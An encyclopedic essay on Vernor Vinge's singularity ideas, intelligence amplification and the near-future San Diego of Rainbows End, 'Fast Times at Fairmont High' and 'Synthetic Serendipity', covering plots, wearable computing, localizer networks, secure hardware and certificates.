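# Rainbows End and "Fast Times at Fairmont High": Vernor Vinge's fiction of gradual intelligence amplification

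## Vernor Vinge, intelligence amplification and the three stories

*Rainbows End* is a 2006 science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge. It shares its setting, San Diego in the 2020s, with two shorter works, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) and "Synthetic Serendipity" (2004). People there have computers in their clothes and see the output through contact lenses. Doctors can reverse some kinds of dementia, and schoolchildren take paid errands from strangers they will never meet. As far as the public knows, no superhuman machine exists. But with the right tools and contacts, ordinary people have gradually become able to find out and do far more than before.

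Vinge (1944–2024, pronounced VIN-jee) knew San Diego well. He took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and then taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. According to *Vernor Vinge* (2008), in the trade magazine Locus, he published his first story in 1965 and retired from teaching in 2000 to write full time. By then he was known for his novella "True Names" (1981), among the first stories to imagine what people later called cyberspace, and for two far-future novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*. Each novel had won the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. In *Rainbows End* he used his old campus, UCSD, as a setting. The epilogue mentions a Warschawski Hall there; Stefan Warschawski supervised Vinge's thesis.

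### The singularity and its four routes

Outside science fiction, Vinge is known mostly for one essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), ran in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.

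Vinge called the appearance of greater-than-human intelligence the technological singularity. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and thought people could not forecast what would happen after it. He reasoned that once something smarter than people drives technical progress, progress speeds up and can produce still smarter minds at ever shorter intervals. Vinge credited the idea of minds producing smarter minds to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" set off by machines that design better machines.

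He distinguished this from faster progress alone. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress going ever faster. Vinge thought the superhuman mind was essential, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. This distinction matters for his fiction, which contains plenty of technical riches but no undisputed superhuman mind. He also did not think the mind had to be a machine. In a 2007 talk quoted by Centauri Dreams, a weblog on space and the future, he gave a later definition that referred to the means to "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

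The "become" was there from the start. The 1993 essay lists four ways in which science might get to superhuman intelligence:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent.
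4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first is what most people mean by artificial intelligence. In the second, the people on the network are part of the entity that wakes up. In the third, there may be no new entity, just a person with very good equipment, and whether that person counts as superhuman is a matter of degree. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose steady improvement was also the main basis for his predicted date.

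The stories contain traces of all four. The third is the most obvious, since nearly everyone wears a computer. The second shows in how characters pool their work with strangers, and the fourth in the medicine that brings old people back from dementia and the drugs that some young people take to think better. Rabbit, a character who may or may not be a person, hints at the first.

Vinge also set *Rainbows End* near the end of his own window for the singularity, yet his characters still have school assignments and family quarrels. He put the action at around 2025 in an interview that Locus published in 2008.

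### Intelligence amplification

Vinge observed that people who talk about superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He thought that networks and interfaces, though they seemed mundane by comparison, could also lead to it, and he called this approach intelligence amplification, or IA. In its broad sense, the term means using tools, networks, drugs or surgery to raise what people can think and do, rather than building a separate artificial mind. Vinge counted any improvement in people's ability to access and share information, writing that with it "in some sense we have achieved an increase over natural intelligence". In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even one without a network connection, could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

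The problem with such a broad definition is that if a library catalogue amplifies intelligence, then IA has gone on for centuries and nothing in particular follows from the latest step. Vinge accepted the first point, writing that IA was proceeding "very naturally", mostly through the work of developers who did not recognise it as IA. But he denied that the steps would always be small.

The idea predates Vinge's name for it. The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby discussed amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that much of problem-solving is selecting the right option from many, and that a machine can multiply a person's power of selection much as an engine multiplies muscle power. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much early research on interactive computing, described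 a partnership in which people would set the goals and frame the questions while computers did the routine work. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, turned this into a research programme with *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system to improve together. Training features heavily in Vinge's fictional San Diego.

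Vinge was 21 when he published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, a story about a chimpanzee whom American researchers have linked to a computer's memory. The link accidentally gives the chimpanzee access to the government's main databank, and it uses what it finds there to plan an escape. It gets away, but strays out of range of the signal and becomes an ordinary chimpanzee again. The officials decide not to try the experiment on a human being, for fear that such a person could conquer the world, and then learn that the Soviet Union is about to try it on one. The story already includes a weakness of amplified minds: they lose their extra intelligence when they lose the connection that provides it.

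By 1993 Vinge was proposing projects that a computer science department could work on. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing software that let users guide the program as much as it informed them. He wanted interfaces that freed people from sitting in front of a machine, and local networks that made a team more effective than its members. He proposed treating such a team as a "combination organism". He called the worldwide Internet a combination human/machine tool, and wrote that progress there was the fastest on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He offered as a small piece of evidence his view that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if their administrators could not turn for help to the "group mind" of Usenet, the discussion network that came before the web.

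The list looks a bit like notes for the fiction. The computer that does not tie its user to one spot became the clothing and lenses of the stories. The Usenet group mind became the answer boards, forums where people solve each other's problems, usually for free. In 1993 Vinge also discussed more drastic measures, including wiring into the optic nerve and giving animal embryos extra sense paths while their brains formed. The San Diego stories use milder methods, with displays worn on the eye and sensors on the skin.

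*Mike Villas's World* (Goldstein, 2004), an article that accompanied "Synthetic Serendipity", made the connection to the singularity explicit. It reported Vinge's belief that within thirty years processors, storage, sensor networks and embedded interfaces would bind human and machine "so intimate[ly] that users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". Except for the ending of one word, the quotation matches Vinge's 1993 description of the third route. Eleven years later, he was still predicting it within thirty years. Vinge also came to favour IA over the other routes, partly because, as he said in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), thousands of researchers were already working on it.

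### Two stories and a novel

"Fast Times at Fairmont High" came first, appearing in November 2001 as the one new piece in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. It won the Hugo for best novella in 2002. Its main character, Juan Orozco, attends a San Diego school that expects students to be able to work both on and off the network, so they take one of their exams without network access. Juan and a classmate, Miriam Gu, investigate odd events in a nature reserve and take along her grandfather William, who is growing a new nervous system as part of a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. They find a colony of intelligent mice. William suspects a secret laboratory, while Miriam decides that the animals are advance publicity for a film.

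The story deals with IA through Juan's secret use of drugs that sharpen his memory and let him put together queries too large for other people. His friend Bertie Todd, whom he knows only through the network, supplies them. By the end, Juan works out that Bertie has given custom drugs to many people and has kept up the friendship with Juan because they worked on him. The story hints that Bertie may not be human.

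"Synthetic Serendipity" followed in July 2004 in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. Goldstein described it as an adaptation from the forthcoming novel. "Synthetic Serendipity" (Vinge, 2004) follows Mike Villas, who is close to failing "bonehead math" at Fairmont High, through one day. While he is trespassing in an amusement park, a player in the form of a giant lizard offers him money to befriend the elderly people who attend classes at his school, some of whom used to be important. One of them, Xiaowen Xu, holds doctorates in physics and electrical engineering and once designed a chip that now appears in the museum section of the parts catalogue, but she can no longer follow a current technical paper. Although Mike was hired to snoop, he has helped her by the end of the day, and he begins to suspect that the lizard is his teacher, Ms. Chumlig.

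*Rainbows End* appeared from Tor Books in May 2006. It won the 2007 Hugo for best novel and the 2007 Locus Award for best science fiction novel. Vinge told Locus that it had taken him about five years, so he must have begun it around the time the first story came out. He found the near future difficult to write about. He had started on a plot about digitising a library before he heard that Google had a similar project, and he had to shift the emphasis to stay ahead of the news.

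Vinge also made the full text of *Rainbows End* free online by 24 August 2007, according to a post by adrianhon (2007) on the community weblog MetaFilter, *Cyberspace, the Singularity, Belief Circles, oh my!*. One commenter attributed this to the book's Hugo nomination, with the result due the following week. Boing Boing, a widely read weblog, publicized the free edition again in November.

The three works share a setting, but some of the characters' names change. Mike Villas in the 2004 *Spectrum* story corresponds to Juan Orozco in the novel, who keeps his name from the 2001 story. Xiaowen Xu becomes Xiu Xiang, and Ralston Blount, a bitter former UCSD provost, becomes Winston Blount, a bitter former dean. Miriam Gu and her grandfather William return as Miri and Robert. Goldstein put the world of the *Spectrum* story in 2020, five years before the novel. In that story, Rainbows End is the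 name of the rest home where Dr. Xu lives. The three works are best read as versions of one imagined place, so a detail from one is good evidence of what Vinge was thinking about but weaker evidence of what is true in the others.

Reviewers liked the setting but were more divided over the story. Publishers Weekly found the computer technology in *Rainbows End* dazzling but thought the novel had too little dramatic tension.

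### What happens in *Rainbows End*

Vinge's *Rainbows End* opens as a spy story. In the prologue Günberk Braun, a European intelligence officer, discovers that a seemingly harmless virus and a pattern in an advertisement at a football match have together given some viewers a craving for honeyed nougat. He concludes that somebody has tested a weapon. By chapter 1 he fears the real aim is YGBM ("you gotta believe me"), a technology for making people believe or want whatever its user chooses. Suspicion falls on biotech laboratories in San Diego. Braun and Keiko Mitsuri, of Japanese intelligence, turn to a senior Indian officer, Alfred Vaz, and the three hire Rabbit, an unidentified fixer who appears as a rabbit in a top hat, to get into the laboratories without the Americans' knowledge. The chapter ends by revealing that the YGBM project is Vaz's own. He believes only mind control can save humanity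 from its own weapons, and he means to steer the investigation away from himself.

Chapter 2 introduces Robert Gu, a famous poet who is recovering from Alzheimer's thanks to new medicine. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books likens him to Rip Van Winkle. Robert has been cruel to his family for most of his life. He now lives with his son Bob and daughter-in-law Alice, both Marine officers, and their thirteen-year-old daughter, Miri. He takes remedial classes at Fairmont High, where Juan helps him with the technology. His gift for poetry has not returned with the rest of his mind. Rabbit, a voice Robert knows as the Mysterious Stranger, offers to restore it. Far Sector (2006) described Robert as selling his soul, and perhaps his family, in exchange.

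Robert joins Winston Blount, the librarian Carlos Rivera and a man named Tommie in a plot against a company that is shredding the UCSD library's books to scan them. Rabbit uses the four to get into the laboratories. On the same night, two belief circles, each a group of users who maintain a shared imaginary world, fight over the library in front of a vast online audience. The riot gets out of control, the building tears loose from its foundations and Marines land on the campus. The conspirators nearly blow up that end of San Diego.

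The ending settles only some of this. The paper books are gone, but the library survives and the two circles run it together. There are rumours of scandals in the three foreign intelligence services. Robert has found that he likes technical work. He has also learned that Lena, the wife he drove away and believed dead, is alive, and he writes to her every day without an answer. In the epilogue, Carlos tells Robert that an unexpected treatment has cured his own damage from just-in-time training, a fast, immersive way of learning a skill that can leave the learner trapped in that skill. Carlos had asked Rabbit for a cure. Robert had assumed that Rabbit was finished and had accepted losing the poetry. The novel ends with him on the sunny plaza, asking himself whether he can have it all.

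Vinge never published a sequel to *Rainbows End*. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, reviewed the book for MIT Technology Review in *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) and reported that Vinge was planning a sequel that would go further into Rabbit's nature. Two years later Vinge told Locus that the novel "cries out for a sequel" but that waiting ten years might be a good idea.

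### The dedication

Vinge opens *Rainbows End* with an odd dedication, "To the Internet-based cognitive tools that are changing our lives". He names Wikipedia, Google and eBay, along with others of their kind "now and in the future".

By calling these "cognitive", Vinge classes them as equipment for thinking, though in 2006 most people would have called them an encyclopedia, a search engine and an auction site. His classification follows from his 1993 definition of IA, since each makes it easier to get at information or to pass it on. None of them was an attempt to build a mind. Each relies on contributions from very large numbers of people, whether articles, links between pages, or bids and ratings. This suggests that, of the four routes in the 1993 essay, Vinge has in mind the one in which large computer networks and their users together become superhumanly intelligent.

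eBay looks like the stray in the list, and Vinge does not explain it there. "Synthetic Serendipity" offers a clue. When the lizard hires Mike, the promise of payment takes the form of a digital certificate that hangs in the air between them, and the boy takes the deal seriously because the certificate tests valid and eBay stands behind it. He has no idea who is paying him. A system that lets strangers rely on each other's promises allows them to combine what they know, and Vinge seems to have counted that as a gain in intelligence as much as a gain in trade.

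Brand read the book as imagining how the tools in its dedication might develop over the next two decades. In a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, also titled *Rainbows End*, Stoddard (2006) found no radical new technologies in the novel, only continued progress that one could extrapolate from the present, including "the amplification of human intelligence through networking." Vinge similarly told Locus that the book was "an entirely straightforward extrapolation" of trends that were still going strong. Mind control by virus and advertisement fits that description less well, though Vinge gave it a history of decades of laboratory research.

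Vinge illustrates this on the first page of the prologue, where schoolchildren in Algiers announce that a respiratory epidemic is crossing the Mediterranean. They worked it out from antibody data collected by the mass-transit systems of Algiers and Naples, and within three hours amateurs in other cities have confirmed it with contagion maps. The European Center for Defense Against Disease, which has an enormous budget and once kept a cult's engineered plague from spreading worldwide, has missed the epidemic.

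## The wearable computers and the network they depend on

The Algiers schoolchildren could spot an epidemic because sensors had already collected the data and anyone could access it. Vinge puts similar sensors all over San Diego, and chapter 4 of the novel shows an everyday use of them. Juan Orozco is walking to school along a concrete flood channel with Fred and Jerry Radner, twins who are keen gamers. With a small shrug and a twitch, he turns the shrubs around him into scaly tentacles, adds heavy timbers and pennants to the suburban houses, and makes a local boy's home into a castle. He dresses the twins in leather armour and sends them the picture. Fred tells him it is old stuff, and Juan lets it go.

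For this to work, Juan's shirt has to pick up the twitch and recognise it as a command. His computer has to get the imagery, some from its own storage and some over the network, and work out exactly where he is and which way he is looking. Then the lenses on his eyes have to draw each tentacle over a branch and redraw it whenever he moves his head. In his 2004 article, Goldstein asked engineers how close they were to each of these.

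### Reading a twitch

A muscle produces a small electrical signal when it contracts. Doctors had long measured such signals through electrodes on the skin, and Goldstein explained how clothing could use the same method. Electrodes in the shirt pick up the signal, and conductive threads carry it to chips that turn it into numbers. A program then determines whether the wearer meant to move. If so, it looks up the movement in a library of gestures and carries out the command. Telling deliberate movements from others is hard because people shrug and twitch unintentionally all day. Goldstein thought clothes that could do this faultlessly were still years away.

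Blair McIntyre, who worked on augmented reality at Georgia Tech, told Goldstein that people could learn to twitch separate muscles well enough to type, provided the device responded consistently.

Vinge's characters control their wearables through ensemble coding, which combines small gestures with menus worked by eye, and some are much better at it than others. Juan can run background checks on his classmates while nodding at the teacher, Ms. Chumlig. Some of the keenest students never learned the skill, so when she talks about being dealt "deuces and treys", anyone can see their fingers tapping as they look up the words. Robert Gu starts in chapter 11 with a beginner's outfit, whose embroidery hides a net of microprocessors and lasers. After a week of practice, even simple gestures usually fail the first time.

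People who cannot manage the clothes use other equipment. Carlos Rivera, the librarian, wears rings on all his fingers and thumbs for typing. Tommie Parker, one of his fellow plotters, prefers an old laptop. Robert begins with a view-page, a sheet that looks like good writing paper and can imitate any Microsoft system back to the 1980s. He picks Windows ME. The page can show him most of what other people see, but only in a small, flat window he has to hold, and Miri compares it to looking through a keyhole.

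In 2004 engineers had some of the pieces, but not in one garment. Sundaresan Jayaraman had made a machine-washable shirt with sensors and wiring in the fabric that could measure the wearer's heart rate. Its controller was the size of a pager. Thad Starner, a Georgia Tech researcher whom Vinge kept in touch with, walked around campus with a computer in a shoulder bag. The computer had 256 megabytes of memory and an 80-gigabyte disk. He read from a display clipped to his glasses and typed with one hand on a small keyboard. He told Goldstein that within five years the computer would fit in his pocket.

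A NASA team under Chuck Jorgensen tried reading speech instead of gestures. Electrodes on the throat picked up the nerve signals that people produce when they talk very quietly or read to themselves. The software could recognise only the ten digits and simple words such as "stop" and "go", but that was enough to browse the web hands-free.

In September 2025 Meta began selling glasses with a small display in one lens and a wristband that controls the display by reading muscle signals. The band detects hand and finger movements, so it is more limited than the shirts in Vinge's fiction, which can detect a shrug.

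### Drawing on the eye

Robert first sees a display lens in chapter 3, when Miri takes one out at the dinner table. It has the size and shape of an ordinary contact lens, with specks of coloured light swirling in it. It soon loses power on her fingertip and turns white, and when she puts it back, her eye looks as if it has a cataract until the lens warms up. Her mother tells her to get a fresh one. Lenses come by the box, so even a schoolgirl can be careless with one.

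The lenses in the stories paint their pictures directly on the retina. According to Goldstein, Microvision, a company in Washington State, already made much bulkier displays that did this with tiny lasers. Green diode lasers were not yet available, unlike red and blue ones, so full colour was not yet possible. John R. Lewis, a research fellow at the company, insisted that he could build a prototype on a contact lens for $5 million to $10 million.

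His price was for one prototype, and his employer made the parts. Shrinking them was also only part of the work. The moving mirror that steered the light was 2.5 millimetres across. A pupil in bright light is only about 2 to 4 millimetres wide, so a mirror that size in the middle of a lens would block much of the wearer's view. Nearly two decades later, the Californian company Mojo Vision built prototype lenses with a tiny display, but it stopped work on the product in January 2023.

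Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, suggested to Goldstein that engineers might do better to skip the lens and implant a display inside the eye, in front of the retina. Vinge's characters still use displays they can take out at night.

### Finding the branch

To draw a tentacle over a branch, the computer needs the position of Juan's head. Satellite positioning in 2004 was accurate to metres, or to centimetres at best. According to Goldstein, this limited ARQuake, a version of the shooting game *Quake* that researchers at the University of South Australia played outdoors with computers in their backpacks and displays on their heads. The game worked quite well when the monsters were more than 10 metres away, but closer monsters walked through walls.

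The reason is that an error in the player's position shifts nearby objects more than distant ones. If the computed position is off by a metre, a monster 10 metres away appears about 6 degrees out of place, but one 2 metres away can be out by 27 degrees. Within a metre or two of a three-storey building, the walls blocked the satellite signal and the game could not locate the player. Wayne Piekarski, one of the developers, recommended putting all the interesting action in the open.

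Vinge uses localizers instead. These are thumb-sized radio nodes with three small antenna fins, and thousands of them lie around the landscape. Each one works out its position from its neighbours. It sends a train of radio pulses to another node and times the reply, which gives the distance because radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The nodes also share their measurements with one another. Enough distances determine the network's shape, except that its mirror image fits them equally well. They don't determine its place on the map, so a few nodes must start with known positions.

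Neighbouring nodes in the network Goldstein described were 10 to 20 metres apart, and each node communicated with about a dozen others. The fictional park on Pyramid Hill uses such a network to track players to within a fraction of a millimetre. Tracking that precise would require the nodes to time their pulses to within a few trillionths of a second.

Vinge took the localizer from Robert Fleming and Cherie Kushner, engineers who had spent about ten years developing one at their company, Aether Wire & Location, partly with money from the American military's research agency. He thanks them both in the acknowledgements of *Rainbows End*. Their version was the size of a pager and accurate to within a centimetre. Its nodes used ultra-wideband radio, which spreads very short, weak pulses over a broad range of frequencies. Apple has put ultra-wideband chips in iPhones since 2019, and these also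 measure distance by timing pulses. But a phone uses its chip to find a tag or another phone nearby, without a network of nodes covering the whole city.

In the stories, localizers also make fast data transfer possible. The radio links can carry only small amounts of data, so nodes and clothes use narrow laser beams to exchange anything bigger, such as moving pictures. The lasers have to be aimed, so the fast network depends on the positioning network.

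### The broken node at Pyramid Hill

Later on the same walk, the Radner twins show Juan what happens when a localizer is missing. Their uncle works for the county's flood control department, and they have borrowed his access to its view of the area. This view shows the boys the drainage pipe 15 feet below them and, in faint violet, a map of the network. They stop at a clearing with no localizer within 30 feet.

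The nodes around the clearing cannot fix their positions precisely, so the lasers have no target and the fast links drop out. Sensors still send a few readings, but nobody can tell exactly where they come from, so anyone watching from outside has only a vague idea of what is happening in the clearing. Thirty feet is about 9 metres, less than the spacing Goldstein gave, so Vinge must have imagined a denser network, or else the hillside and scrub obstruct the signals.

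The county has already tried to patch the gap with a node that now hangs in a small tree and returns an error message. Flying robots will replace it at twilight, but the twins would rather do it themselves. Juan climbs the tree and knocks the old node down. The twins smash it with a rock, and Juan puts up one they have tampered with, which carries their uncle's access codes. On the violet map, the haze sharpens into bright spots as the nodes calculate their positions. The laser links come back and the park's property markers appear. The network now lists the boys as county employees, so they walk into an expensive amusement park without paying.

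The dead spot hides the boys for a few minutes, but the new node gets them in. Its codes are genuine, so the rest of the network accepts what it sends. In "Synthetic Serendipity", where Vinge tells nearly the same story about Mike Villas, the county has closed the gap by the time school is over.

The nodes also create a lot of litter. Juan thinks the dead ones are more trouble than bird droppings. In chapter 8, Robert drives out to the desert to get away from everything and kicks a node, a grey lump with three antennas. He walks another two miles before a voice in his ear announces that he is leaving the labelled part of the park, and even beyond that there is a slow emergency signal.

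### Delay

A picture can also be in the wrong place because it arrives late. If someone turns their head at 100 degrees a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts the image 5 degrees behind, and most people feel sick when the image and the world slide apart like this. Will Wright, the designer of *The Sims*, told Goldstein this was the main obstacle to immersive games. Lanier had been developing room-sized displays that people in different places could share. He put their delays at 40 to 50 milliseconds and thought Vinge's kind of realism needed 10 or less.

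Some effects can work without the network. When the dinosaur at Pyramid Hill bites Fred, his own computer could hold the data on the dinosaur's teeth and control the parts of his shirt that squeeze him. Linking players on opposite sides of a continent is harder. Lanier wanted to place large computers midway between them to predict what each person should see next. In 2000 he had helped with a similar demonstration, in which a supercomputer centre in Pittsburgh linked people in North Carolina and New York State as they moved virtual furniture around a shared room.

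Light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. San Diego is roughly 9,000 kilometres from Chile, so a signal takes at least about 45 milliseconds to get there by fibre. The computer therefore has to predict what the distant person is doing and then correct the picture.

In chapter 14, Vinge treats network delay as comedy. Robert, Juan and Xiu Xiang meet some children from Chile on the school running track, and together they try to make a seven-foot purple stuffed animal dance. Each player controls only part of its body. It keeps time for a moment, but the delay is about half a second and varies from almost nothing to well over a second, so the players keep correcting mistakes that have already changed. The animal ends up on its back with its legs thrashing. The delay is far longer than physics requires, and Juan explains that game companies give away bad connections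 so that people get annoyed and pay for better ones.

### Silent messages, shared views and visitors

In silent messaging, the sender texts with small movements instead of visible typing, and the words appear in the recipient's view. In the first chapter of *Rainbows End*, three intelligence officers use it to discuss Rabbit while talking to Rabbit. Keiko Mitsuri says aloud that she is enjoying a park in Barcelona, then silently tells her colleagues that she is in her office in Tokyo. During a short pause in her lecture, Ms. Chumlig silently threatens to make Juan repeat her course, while the rest of the class thinks she is looking at her notes.

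Receiving a message is easier than sending one. When Juan silently asks Winston Blount whether Blount can read his message, Blount answers out loud. While secretly coaching Juan during the game with the Chileans, Miri warns Xiang not to message back, because Xiang is still so slow at it that Robert will get suspicious. Senders can also stay anonymous or delay a message. In chapter 13, Miri threatens to make Juan's school records look as if he had tampered with them, in a message set to arrive several hours after their argument.

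People share pictures in much the same way. To look at someone else's imagery, a user needs its identifier and permission to use it. Juan estimates that 300 or 400 nodes are in sight of Robert's clothes on the running track, and that each could run dozens of overlays. One school field could therefore have thousands of versions, more than anyone could look at. Most people use a few public views and whatever their friends send them. They cannot always choose what they see, since Fairmont High puts its school news on all the interior walls on weekday mornings.

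The same system lets people visit places without going there. At the Barcelona meeting only Alfred Vaz is really in the café, and the other two officers are images in the chairs beside him. They pay rent for three places, and the waiter keeps coming back because real customers are waiting. A good image takes skill as well as equipment. When a graduate student called Zulfikar Sharif appears in Robert's bedroom to ask for an interview, his shadows fall the wrong way and his shoes sink a quarter of an inch into the floor. A woman in black has recently visited Sharif in his university cafeteria, and her shadow matched the lighting more precisely than he had thought anyone could manage.

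None of these images has any substance. The four-storey dinosaur on Pyramid Hill can pick Juan up because there is a large robot underneath the image. McIntyre pointed out to Goldstein that such a robot would have to be much the same size and shape as the dinosaur, or it would bite people at the wrong moment. In chapter 13, Miri makes the way to her grandmother's house look like an ancient forest, but she has no robots. She stumbles on steps that do not quite match the image. The sky looks overcast, but the sun is still hot on her back, and the chair she sits in looks upholstered but is hard plastic.

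### The Secure Hardware Environment

In chapter 9 Rabbit turns up uninvited in Vaz's office, in a bombproof basement under Mumbai, and sits down in the visitor's chair. The image fits the chair perfectly, so Rabbit must have gained control of the office's own localizers. Vaz fears that Rabbit has broken the Secure Hardware Environment (SHE), on which all modern security rests. His analysts take almost eighty hours to find the real explanation, a combination of faulty software and careless settings. They are embarrassed, but Vaz is relieved that the SHE was not broken.

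A system like the SHE is a layer of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot alter. It can check what software the machine is running and certify the result to others. Computer makers were already promoting a modest version, a chip called the Trusted Platform Module, while Vinge was writing. The San Diego network could hardly work without such a system. A localizer that reported false timings would cause errors in its neighbours' calculated positions, and a stranger's computer could misreport which program it was running.

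The novel's older engineers resent the drawbacks of this. Tommie complains in chapter 12 that there are now police in every gadget and somebody collecting royalties on every keystroke. He also says a flip-flop, the basic circuit for storing a single bit, now takes ten thousand transistors. A handful used to be enough, so the rest must be overhead. His complaint about the police has some basis, since the Department of Homeland Security has its own logic in all hardware.

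Xiang designed the SHE and won a presidential medal for secure computation in 2010. Like Dr. Xu in the short story, she has since fallen behind. She learned science by building model rockets and radio controllers. She tells Miri that layers of "automated bureaucracy" now come between people and real things, and she thinks the SHE is partly to blame.

The SHE also cannot protect people from their own decisions. The woman in black offers to introduce Sharif to Robert, whose poetry he loves, in return for full access to his wearable. The maker's first rule is to give such access only to parents and spouses, and it warns that even this is risky. Sharif grants it anyway. Afterwards he checks his system several times and finds nothing wrong, but then realises that a system under someone else's control would give the same result. In fact, Miri is using his wearable to reach Robert, her grandfather,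 and by the time Sharif guides Robert to the university library, someone else is using it too.

### Certificates

Much of what strangers accept from one another in the novel comes as a certificate, a digital statement signed by somebody else. Web browsers already use certificates to check that a shopping site is genuine. The issuer signs the statement with a secret key, and anyone can use a matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. To confirm that the public key belongs to the issuer, the user checks another certificate, signed by someone better known. The chain ends with a certificate authority, an organisation that the user's computer already trusts.

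In chapter 1, every freight container in the port of Barcelona is certified to hold no nuclear weapon, plague or radiation bomb, a guarantee that rests on physical security as well as cryptography. Sharif's deal with the woman in black produces a cloud of certificates that give her the access he has agreed to. When the giant lizard hires Juan, it pays him with a certificate backed by Bank of America, where the short story has eBay. Juan can see the amount and a schedule of bonuses, but the numbers are hidden in a section on the rights of anyone he recruits.

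The certificate does not show who wants the work done, or why. In the short story, Mike tries to find out by sending a couple of hundred queries, mostly to certificate authorities. Vinge explains that people and programs often use even sound certificates stupidly, so Mike has some hope of finding a clue. He gets a few promising answers, but they may be false information planted by a group called the Friends of Privacy.

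Withdrawing a certificate is harder than issuing one. The issuer cannot erase a signature once copies are in circulation, so it has to publish a notice that the certificate is no longer valid, and everyone who relies on the certificate has to check for that notice. If the certificate belongs to an authority, revoking it also invalidates everything that depends on the authority's signature. The more a person does through certificates, the more a single revocation can take away, as Rabbit discovers late in *Rainbows End*.

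Tommie wants stronger assurance than a chain of signatures. When Sharif's image joins the plotters on the sixth floor of the university library in chapter 12, Tommie finds nothing he can trust in Sharif's biography. For all he can tell, Sharif might be a committee. Tommie says trust has to begin with meeting someone in person. Sharif tells him to look out of the window, and Tommie sees him waving from a bench by the path below.

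## How one person becomes more capable

Nearly everyone in Vinge's San Diego can use the network, and most people can afford some kind of wearable computer, but they do not all benefit equally. Mike Villas has a wearable and knows how to use it, yet he is close to failing mathematics. Dr. Xu has two doctorates but cannot make sense of a parts catalogue. Vinge imagined several ways for people like these to improve. His schoolchildren mostly improve by practising with their tools. Some characters take drugs or go through just-in-time training, which work faster but can damage them. The oldest characters depend on doctors, who can regrow a nervous system but cannot promise that the patient will be the same person afterward.

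### Exams with and without the network

"Fast Times at Fairmont High", available in Spanish in *El monstruo de las galletas* (Vinge, 2003), takes place during the final exams of eighth grade, when Juan Orozco and his classmates are thirteen. The school's motto is that it tries very hard not to become obsolete, which the pupils assume refers to the teachers.

Ms. Wilson's mathematics exam comes first. Her pupils must work alone and may not look for answers outside the room, but they can use their software. Most of the ten questions are harder than anything in the old Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the median score is often zero or one out of 120. Juan, who thinks of himself as an ordinary pupil, gets six right. He credits practice, symbolic software (programs that manipulate formulas) and Ms. Wilson's endless talk of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for approaching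 a problem.

Only two pupils answer all ten. One is Miriam Gu, who seems to have done it honestly. The other is Juan's friend Bertie Todd, who attends remotely from Chicago. Bertie is hopeless at abstract problems but brilliant at getting the right answers out of other people, and he all but admits to Juan that he did so here. If he cheated and nobody caught him, he asks, doesn't that prove that "isolated skills" are just academic chatter?

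The remaining exams differ in how much help they allow. In the vocational exam, pupils have to learn something dull very quickly. In the "unlimited" exam, a team can use any legal resource anywhere in the world, but it passes only if it earns three times the tuition fee of each member. Pupils taking the "local" exam can keep their computers and a network among themselves, but they have to work together in person, without outside contact. They give up computers for the exam in unassisted skills, which they call the naked exam. The staff take them somewhere safe for it, perhaps an Amish village or an out-of-date suburb.

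Some parents hate the naked exam. At a school assembly, one father apparently takes over his daughter Patsy's image and argues with the principal, Mr. Alcalde, in her voice. He says the children have had civilisation around them all their lives and are excellent at using it, and he asks why the school would take it away and put them at risk. Alcalde answers that unassisted skills are the best protection against a system failure, and that a school whose graduates cannot cope with an outage has not educated them properly. He defends the exam as a kind of insurance, without claiming that what a child can do alone is the child's real ability. The father has a point, since these children will spend nearly all of their lives connected.

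With their tools, the children can compete with much older people. Alcalde sends Bertie to a school near Chicago to take the local exam with seventeen- and eighteen-year-olds. The children are afraid of becoming obsolete, as Juan's father did. Luis Orozco spent three years learning the programming system Regna 5 and became one of the world's leading experts in it. The skill earned him a salary for about two years, and then nobody needed it. Now he wanders around the kitchen, and images from soap operas float around him while he eats. His wife, Isabel, has done better by answering questions about San Diego County. Most of her jobs last seconds or minutes, and she describes her work as hundreds of tiny professions, hardly any of which depend on the latest technology. Juan loves her but thinks the work is a dead end. He wants to learn the best new skills in days and replace them as soon as they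 go out of date.

### The search at Torrey Pines

Miriam asks Juan to be her partner for the local exam because her friend Annette dared her to, and Bertie secretly put Annette up to it. Miriam's one condition is that nobody may join them remotely. When Juan arrives at her house, he hears small popping noises and feels something burn his ankle. Miriam is destroying devices that somebody planted on his clothes without his knowledge.

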